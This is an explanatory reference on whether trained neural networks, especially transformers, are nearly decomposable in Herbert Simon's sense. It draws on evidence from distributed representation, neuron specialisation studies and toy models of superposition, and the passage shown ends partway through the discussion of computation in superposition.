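# Are neural networks nearly decomposable? The evidence from distributed representation, superposition and self-repair

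## What is near-decomposability, and what would it mean for a neural network?

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, though not negligibly, between them. In a company, for example, people deal with others in their own department all day and with other departments now and then. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea around 1960 and argued that complex systems in nature and society tend to be nearly decomposable. An investigator can study the subsystems of such a system one at a time and then combine the results.

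Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take artificial neural networks apart in much this way to work out in detail how a trained network computes its outputs. Three findings seem to count against the method. Networks spread a representation over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things (distributed representation). They store more features of their input than they have dimensions (superposition). When an experimenter disables one component, others sometimes partly compensate (self-repair). How much these findings count against the method depends on what near-decomposability requires.

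### Simon's two conditions

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave two conditions for near-decomposability. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", through some total or average of what goes on in them. He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then some hours later the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly one temperature. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

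The mathematics comes from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Write the strength of every interaction into a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each elementary part. If the system falls into wholly separate subsystems, one can order the parts so that every nonzero entry lies in a square block on the diagonal. In a nearly decomposable system the entries outside the blocks are small instead of zero. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, put this compactly:

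A = A* + εC

Here A is the matrix that turns the system's state at one step into its state at the next, A* is block-diagonal, C contains the links between blocks, and ε is much smaller than 1.

Four cells in a row are enough to see it work. The first two form one pair and start at 30 and 10 degrees; the other two form a second pair and start at 8 and 0. At each step, 0.4 of the temperature difference within a pair moves from the warmer cell to the cooler, and 0.01 of the difference between the second and third cells moves across the gap. The matrix is

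```
A = | 0.60  0.40  0     0    |
    | 0.40  0.59  0.01  0    |
    | 0     0.01  0.59  0.40 |
    | 0     0     0.40  0.60 |
```

and the temperatures run as follows.

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

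In the short run, about three steps, each pair almost settles at its own average, 20 or 4, much as it would with a perfect wall between the pairs. The gap between the pairs takes about 70 steps to halve, and during that time the two averages are enough to predict all four cells to within a fraction of a degree. The eigenvalues of the matrix, the factors by which its basic patterns of temperature shrink at each step, show the same separation. Two are about 0.2, for the differences inside the pairs, which vanish quickly. One is 0.99, for the difference between the pairs. The last is exactly 1, because the total heat never changes.

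Raising the middle rate from 0.01 to 0.2 makes the gap between the pairs halve about every four steps. Heat then crosses the middle before the two cells of a pair reach nearly the same temperature, so two averages no longer describe the system adequately. Only one rate has changed, and the layout is the same, so near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Simon noted that how many systems qualify depends on how small one wants ε to be. He called near-decomposability a "rather strong property" that vanishingly few of all thinkable systems have, although he thought it common among systems that actually exist. He also loosened the definition a little to accommodate economies, in which most industries trade mainly with a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

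Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a study of how biologists and psychologists explain complex systems, places near-decomposability on a continuum. At one end are aggregative systems, in which organisation hardly matters and the whole is roughly the sum of its parts. A moving herd is close to this. Next are component systems, in which organisation matters to the whole but each part still works mainly by its own internal principles. These are Simon's nearly decomposable systems. At the far end are integrated systems, in which the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does, through feedback or mutual correction. The book's example is the mitochondrion, once a free-living organism, which biologists cannot now understand apart from the cell around it. An integrated system still has parts, but an account of one part in isolation is likely to be wrong.

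### Why Simon expected the property

Simon's main argument was about how complex things come into being, and he made it with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current sub-assembly. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

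By this argument, complex forms evolve much sooner when they can be built from stable intermediate forms, so hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. The argument supports near-decomposability only indirectly, by relying on sub-assemblies that can survive alone, which must hold together mostly by their own internal forces.

Training a neural network works differently. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would alter the error on a batch of examples, then changes all the numbers slightly at once in the direction that lowers the error. No part ever has to be stable on its own. Interruptions don't destroy progress as they did for Tempus, because an engineer can save the network and resume training later. Stable sub-assemblies therefore don't bring the kind of advantage they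 gave Hora.

Biology suggests a further reason for doubt. Bechtel and Richardson report an objection by Richard Levins and William Wimsatt that parts which adapt to one another become less separable over time, even if they began as independent units. Once the parts reliably stay together, each can specialise in ways that work only when the others are present. For example, some flowering plants depend entirely on one kind of insect for pollination, and some of those insects feed on little besides those plants. The parts of a neural network likewise adapt to one another throughout gradient descent.

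Trained networks may still be nearly decomposable. A task may itself consist of separate parts, and a network that learns it may come to mirror them. But Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability does not carry over to trained networks, so we have to measure whether they have it. Those measurements are open to a worry Simon raised about his own thesis. He wrote that complex systems without a hierarchical structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, which would make the world look more decomposable than it is. Interpretability researchers could likewise make networks look more decomposable than they are by reporting only the mechanisms they managed to separate cleanly.

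### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A neuron is a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer is a set of units that operate at the same stage of the computation.

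A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as passing through the residual stream, a running sum kept for each token position. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from one token's stream into another's. An MLP layer contains neurons and works on each token's stream separately. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

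Some of this design favours near-decomposability. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to subspaces that do not overlap, in which case they do not interact.

Other features of the design count against near-decomposability. All layers share one stream, which recalls the consumption sector in Simon's economy, although the stream only carries information and does not process it. Neurons also have to share directions in the stream, because they far outnumber its dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer network, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber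 its dimensions by a hundred to one.

The main experimental tool is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another input, and looks at what changes. Physiologists reasoned in the same way in the nineteenth century. Bechtel and Richardson warn that this reasoning can mislead, using an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. Removing a certain resistor from a radio makes it hum, but it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. An ablation shows how the rest of the system behaves without the part, and the experimenter still has to infer what the part contributes when everything is working.

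### Carrying the idea over

Simon's definition presupposes a partition, a way of dividing the system into parts, and whether a system counts as nearly decomposable can depend on which partition we choose. If we group the four cells differently, the first with the third and the second with the fourth, both strong links run between groups, and the same system is not nearly decomposable. In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in a standard test model of a power grid, made from three copies of a smaller grid with a few lines between them. The rest of the simulated grid behaved much as before when they collapsed one copy into a single point, but the simulation went badly wrong when they collapsed an arbitrary region instead.

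The candidate parts of a transformer include neurons, attention heads, whole layers, and directions or subspaces of the activations. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice because they are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behavior. Even if one way of dividing a network fails, another may work, so showing that the network is not nearly decomposable is much harder than showing that its neurons are not separate modules.

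A strict partition may also be too strong a requirement. Yu and colleagues argue that the uniformity it requires, with every element in exactly one group and all groups on comparable time scales, "has little reason to emerge spontaneously" in large and varied networks. They use a measure that identifies coherent groups one at a time, so groups may overlap and some elements may belong to no group. A neural network might fail Simon's definition and still contain many of these looser groups.

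Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, goes further and argues that researchers should abandon the assumption that brains are decomposable, partly because functions and physical parts need not match one to one. The same mismatch may occur in artificial networks, but it is less of an obstacle to decomposing them, because an experimenter can read every weight, record every activation and try a partition that follows functions instead of physical units.

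The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of parts. Coupling here means how much a change in one part alters what another part does. Yang (2025) notes in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* that a single system often has several types of interaction and so yields several different networks. In evolution, for example, Shpak and colleagues found that a wide range of fitness landscapes (maps from genotypes to reproductive success) meet the Simon-Ando conditions when genotypes change only through rare point mutations, but that the conditions are hard to meet once genes recombine.

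In a transformer there are at least three ways to measure coupling:

- By weights. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote.
- By the overlap of directions. Two features whose directions in the activations are at right angles do not disturb each other's readout, and features with overlapping directions do.
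- By the effects of ablation, meaning how much the rest of the network changes when one component's output does.

These measures can disagree. A large virtual weight has no effect when the earlier part outputs nothing, and two overlapping features cause no trouble if they never occur together. Ablation measures actual effects, but in a network that the experimenter has altered.

Time is the most awkward part of the analogy. Simon's conditions contrast a short run with a long run, and in the four-cell example the same matrix applies at every step until the cells reach equilibrium. A forward pass goes through each layer once, with different weights in each, and then stops. Treating depth as time would assume that early layers settle what happens within each part before later layers bring the parts together, and there is no reason to expect that. It is safer to keep the purpose of the two conditions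 and drop the reference to time. The short-run condition then means that what one part does should change little when another part changes. The long-run condition means that, where parts do affect each other, a brief summary of one should be enough to predict its effect on the other.

Three tests follow from this. They are this reference's own and not Simon's, and a network can pass one and fail another.

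1. The partition test: is there a way of dividing the network into parts with weak coupling between them? Trivial answers do not count. The whole network taken as a single part passes automatically, and tells nobody anything.
2. The input test: does the coupling stay weak on the inputs the network actually meets? Strong links that those inputs never activate do no harm, while links that look negligible on average may matter a great deal on a few important inputs.
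3. The removal test: when an experimenter ablates one part, do the others go on doing what they did before? In the four cells, emptying the second pair of heat barely disturbs the first pair over the next three steps. A network whose remaining parts change their behaviour at once would fail, even if the overall output stayed the same.

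## If each neuron serves many functions, can the functions still be separated?

Distributed representation is much older than the transformer. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple neuron-like units, recommended it as an efficient way to store knowledge. Some connectionists and philosophers also took it to mean that such networks have no parts worth picking out.

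### The connectionist case

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes an alternative in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps to represent many items. To store a new item, the network changes many connection strengths very slightly. These changes add up for the new pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. Since every connection helps to store many patterns, the memory of one item has no separate location in the network.

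A network that stores items as overlapping patterns generalises without extra machinery. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so its predictions about gorillas change too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall mainly on the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions stays with the units specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that orthogonal patterns would stop items from affecting each other but would also prevent this generalisation. Some coupling between stored items is therefore useful to a network trained to generalise.

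For the same reason, a distributed network's performance declines gradually as it loses units, which connectionists called graceful degradation. Losing a few units slightly degrades the representations of many items, whereas in a network with one unit per item, it wipes out a few items completely.

Broadly tuned units can together encode a feature more precisely than narrowly tuned ones. Suppose *n* units each respond to one of a set of overlapping zones of radius *r* in a *k*-dimensional space. The set of active units changes whenever a moving point crosses the edge of a zone, and the point crosses more edges when the zones are larger. Hinton and colleagues showed that accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*ᵏ⁻¹. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge segment in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The scheme works only if few features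 are present at once, because several features in the same zone become hard to tell apart.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a philosophical conclusion from networks of this kind. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. To show a memory that does not work this way, they built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

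This network had only 73 adjustable numbers (64 weights into the hidden units, four out of them, and five constants added to units), and many of them took part in every judgement. It also generalised to propositions outside its training set, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part held the extra proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist.

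Neuropsychologists who infer the mind's parts from the effects of brain damage usually assume that the undamaged parts work as before. In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994), the psychologist Martha Farah called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general, because the parts of the brain interact. One of her examples was a network whose units for meaning were divided into visual and functional groups. Damage to the visual units impaired its knowledge of living things most, although no part of the network was devoted to living things.

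This evidence supports the claim that single units are often unspecialised. The network may still have separable parts, because single units are only one way to divide it. Hinton and colleagues expected a large system to use different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The proposition network is also an extreme case, because it has only four hidden units. They allow only four directions at right angles to one another, so the 16 propositions could not each have had an independent direction, whatever axes we chose.

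### Changing the axes

Functions can be separable even when every neuron serves several of them. For example, a network could carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* as the first neuron's activation and *a* − *b* as the second's. Silencing either neuron would corrupt both quantities. But an experimenter could delete *a* and keep *b* intact by removing the sum of the two activations and leaving their difference unchanged. The two functions are perfectly separate along axes at 45 degrees to those of the neurons.

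Separating two quantities sometimes requires skewed axes because rotating the original ones is not enough. If the first neuron carries *a* + *b* and the second carries *b* alone, the directions for *a* and *b* are not at right angles. An experimenter can delete either quantity without changing the other by using axes along those two directions, but no pair of perpendicular axes allows this.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into a graded test. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and split the result into one block for function A, one for function B and a remainder. The matrix can be of three kinds, each of which includes the one before:

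- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A rotation allows each block to be a set of directions, with all directions at right angles.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the axes, within a limit.

Their clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. They train the matrix so that each block holds enough information for its own task, then set one block to zero at every step and run the network on new trials. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Their index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative.

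In one experiment, a network had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and got about 87% right on each. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller intended loss is about 31 points and the larger unintended loss about 4, which makes the index roughly 0.28. Although the scale runs to 1, the index could not have gone much above 0.37 here, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy.

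The other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Some used the softplus activation function, whose outputs are always positive, and others used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The first two rows below compare responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that share no computation.

| Network and tasks | Sets of neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
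|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion or colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh results show that functions can be separable even when individual neurons are not specialised. Searching for the best grouping of neurons improved the result only from 0.00 to 0.08, but rotating the same activations separated the two tasks well. These networks therefore fail the partition test with neurons as the parts but do much better with subspaces.

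How well the functions separate depends heavily on the tasks. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate reporting the stronger stimulus from two variants of the same task, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a distracting second set. The index never rose above about 0.05, whichever linear map they used. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder cut accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the two functions also use shared or duplicated information outside their own blocks.

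Several controls indicate that the method finds existing structure rather than creating the separation its training searches for. Random maps that stretched the axes by the same amounts gave an index of 0.0009 in the motion and colour networks, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category, which the content determines. However, it looks only for the two functions that the researchers name in advance.

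The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained a map to separate what a picture shows from how it looks, using photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. They then looked up each test picture's nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. For sets of neurons, the ratio was 1.1. Three language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) showed a similar pattern for grammar and meaning. In the ResNet family of vision models, however, style hardly separated from content.

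The abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval. Retrieval shows that the blocks hold different information, but not whether the model uses them separately. The motion and colour networks show that a direction can hold information without accuracy depending much on it. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Saha and colleagues propose testing for separate use by removing the content block and seeing whether object recognition suffers while judgements of texture survive.

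### Specialised neurons in large language models

In large language models, some separation is visible without changing axes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, the team multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. The product estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation were replaced with its activation on the other problem.

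They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 per model. For two tasks in the same domain, an average of 12.9% of the neurons on at least one of the two lists were on both. For tasks in different domains, the average was 3.0%. This means that two tasks in the same domain shared roughly a quarter of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared about 6%.

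The team also replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with misleading ones, taken from the alternative version of the problem, while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Language was the most distinct domain. Replacing the activations of its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. Social reasoning was the least distinct, with drops of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

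GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but not the finer divisions among kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the wording of the prompts alone does not produce the grouping, but the evidence is weak because a neuron's importance for a task the model cannot do means little. Han and colleagues found stronger evidence when they controlled for how similar the prompts were and domain still predicted overlap.

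Looking only at the top 0.1% of neurons leaves out most of what the models do. When Han and colleagues widened the selection to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, ablating the top 5% reduced performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. The loss also depends on the type of ablation. When they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% in that model with average values instead of misleading ones, the loss within a domain was 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. The analysis also covered only MLP neurons, not attention heads, and only at the last token of the prompt. The neurons that matter most for a task are thus fairly specialised, while a much larger population with weaker effects is largely shared across domains. Whether that counts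 as weak coupling depends on how small Simon's ε must be.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found that few neurons strongly favour a single domain. They tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of four domains. One set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the other was four groups of academic subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). They measured how much of each neuron's activity fell in a single domain, where 25% would mean no preference. Among 939,008 neurons, none reached 60% for any group of subjects, while between 0.65% and 1.14% did for one of the languages or code.

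They then switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. For the languages and code, the damage stayed almost entirely in the target domain. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability given to the correct next token fell on average to about a thirtieth of its former level in that domain and barely changed in the others. For the academic subjects, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points in the target group and by 3 to 8 points elsewhere. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's group from the activations more than 85% of the time.

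Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text use largely different tokens, so training on one mostly adjusts weights that the other doesn't need. Biology and physics questions share English grammar and much academic vocabulary, so they adjust the same weights. This explanation also fits the recurrent networks, where unrelated tasks separated and overlapping ones did not. But Armstrong and colleagues didn't test it by training a model on altered data, and they partly guessed at what the three models' training data contained. Separate training text also doesn't guarantee that the neurons selective for it serve only one function. Switching off the neurons selective for code cut the models' scores on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points, although the problems are in English.

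The paper claims that such specialised populations form only where the training data divides at the level of tokens. The separate neurons that Han and colleagues found for physical and social reasoning, both tested in English, are evidence against this. One study ranked neurons by how active they were and the other by how much they affected the answer, and the models were of very different sizes. Still, the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, damage to the target subject was up to 2.4 times the damage elsewhere. The comparable ratio in Qwen2.5-32B was about 9 for the top 0.1% of neurons, but 4.7 for the top 1% and 2.6 for the top 5%. Neither team tried a rotation, so academic subjects may still separate along other axes.

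### Double dissociation without modules

All three of the 2026 papers rely on some form of double dissociation, which neuropsychologists learned some time ago to treat with care. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut examined a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading into the meaning units impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a set of connections that cleaned up the pattern of meaning impaired concrete words more. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word, but concrete words had richer meanings and relied more on the clean-up. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size in the same place could have different effects, so a few individual cases can mislead.

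A double dissociation therefore shows that two functions depend to different degrees on the damaged parts, but not that each part serves only one function. Uneven reliance on shared parts would explain Han and colleagues' results for physical and social reasoning about as well as separate modules would, because damage aimed at either domain also impaired others. It is a less natural explanation where the unintended damage is close to zero, as with Chinese and English, or a tenth of the intended damage, as with motion and colour.

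Lesions that separate two tasks only by luck are a smaller worry, because Han and colleagues averaged over 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, and Saha and colleagues, who searched for the split that best separates two tasks, tested it on new trials and against random maps. But Farah's objection applies even to a clean result. If task B survives without part A, we still don't know how much A and B influence each other when both are working.

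## Does superposition tie a network's features together?

Changing the axes can separate functions only if there are at least as many axes as functions. A layer with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand independent directions, and many researchers think language models represent far more properties of their input than that.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a reference to a particular person. Networks usually represent a feature as a direction in their activations. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. Because the directions overlap, one active feature produces a false signal in the readout of another, which is called interference.

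Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, like the pair that carried *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. But with five features in two dimensions, rotating, stretching or skewing the axes can't give each feature its own, because a two-dimensional space has only two axes. An experimenter who deletes one feature's direction also removes parts of the others.

### Why rare features share dimensions

The argument that networks do this comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks on artificial data in which each of *n* features is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of values *x* into *m* numbers, *Wx*, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs the list:

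x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance *I*ᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented each of the five most important features in its own dimension and left out the rest. As the features became rarer, it also represented less important ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A linear version, without the ReLU, never used superposition.

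A small calculation shows why. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, each is active with probability *p*, and the biases are zero. If the network drops one feature, the expected squared error is *p*/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. If it gives them opposite directions and only one is active, the ReLU removes the negative false signal in the other's output. Errors then occur only when both are active, and the expected error is *p*²/3. For features active 5% of the time, that is a twentieth of the error from dropping one. Without the ReLU, the false signals would remain and the error would be 2*p*/3, twice that from dropping a feature. If both features are always active, sharing loses its advantage even with the ReLU, because a nonzero bias can set the dropped feature's output to its average value.

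Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's own vector. The denominator adds up the squared distance that each feature's vector, including this one, extends along this feature's direction (Ŵᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1). A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature that the network does not represent scores 0.

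### Pairs and pentagons

In this report's own interpretation, the matrix WᵀW can serve as a version of Simon's interaction matrix, with features as the elementary parts. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount that one unit of feature *j* adds to the readout of feature *i*.

Four features in two dimensions can form two opposite pairs, one along each axis:

```
WᵀW = |  1  -1   0   0 |
      | -1   1   0   0 |
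      |  0   0   1  -1 |
      |  0   0  -1   1 |
```

With zero biases, the network behaves as follows.

| Active features | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0.8 | 0.8, −0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.5 | 0.8, −0.8, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at 0.8 and 2 at 0.5 | 0.3, −0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two outputs are perfect. In the third, the two features in a pair interfere, so the network outputs feature 1 at less than half its strength and does not recover feature 2 at all. But neither pair ever affects the other. The network has twice as many features as dimensions, yet it is still completely decomposable if we treat the pairs as its parts.

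Five equally rare and important features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon instead. Each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features opposite:

```
WᵀW = |  1     0.31 -0.81 -0.81  0.31 |
      |  0.31  1     0.31 -0.81 -0.81 |
      | -0.81  0.31  1     0.31 -0.81 |
      | -0.81 -0.81  0.31  1     0.31 |
      |  0.31 -0.81 -0.81  0.31  1    |
```

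Each feature gets 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5 of a dimension. No block can be split off, because any division of the five features into two groups leaves at least two of the −0.81 links running between the groups, and these are as strong as any link within a group. If features 1 and 3 are active at 0.8 and 0.5 and the biases are zero, the output is about 0.4 for feature 1, zero for feature 3, and 0.4 for feature 2, even though feature 2 is inactive. Trained networks reduce such errors with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off the weaker false signals.

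Whether a network in superposition is nearly decomposable therefore depends partly on how its features are arranged, and that arrangement can change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rare enough, the network stopped representing it and the other four switched to two separate pairs.

### What happens with more features

Larger toy networks mostly arranged their features in small, separate groups. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and found that each feature's share of a dimension tended to be one of a few values, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. These correspond to features arranged as tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Each shape can occupy a small subspace at right angles to the rest, so that features in different shapes don't interfere. A network can therefore be divided into these groups even if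 some of them, such as pentagons, can't be divided further.

The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Where there was room, networks placed features that were active at the same time nearly at right angles. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, often in opposite directions. Coupling was thus weakest between features that were active together, where it would have done the most harm, and some of the largest entries in WᵀW linked features that never occurred together. Such a network looks more strongly coupled from its weights alone than it is on the inputs it was trained for.

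The tidy shapes may occur only in small cases, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In networks below a critical width, some features got vectors of nearly equal length and the rest got vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented every feature. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

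The theory that best matches these larger networks treats the overlaps as random. The mean squared overlap between two features is about 1/*m*, so at a width *m* of 1,000 a typical overlap is about 0.03. Every feature overlaps slightly with nearly every other, so no group of features is separate from the rest. Each overlap is negligible by itself, but together they matter: under Guo and colleagues' formula, the false signals from 50 active features at that width combine into noise about a quarter as strong as an average active feature.

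This weak coupling differs from Simon's because it links thousands of individual features rather than strongly bound subsystems. His second condition partly holds, since the number of active features is enough to predict the typical size of the noise, though not which readouts it will raise or lower. Beyond the critical width, widening the network reduces the reconstruction error roughly as 1/*m*. But the error also grows with about the square of the number of active features, so a wider network that uses more features at once may gain little.

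Real language models show the same relation between overlap and width, at least for tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the final matrix, which has one row for each possible next token, in models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens and the rows have at most a few thousand dimensions. The models represented the tokens with overlapping vectors instead of dropping the rare ones, and mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width.

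This is good evidence of superposition in the output matrix, but tokens are only a stand-in for the features inside a model. Random vectors would also have the 1/*m* pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether features form groups. Liu and colleagues also found that the part of the models' prediction error that depends on size falls as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 that their toy model predicts. This is indirect support, because the layers between input and output also contribute to the error.

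### Where the coupling does harm

Networks also compute with the features they store, and superposition can bind neurons together in these computations. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When features were sparse, the networks used polysemantic neurons to handle more features than they had neurons.

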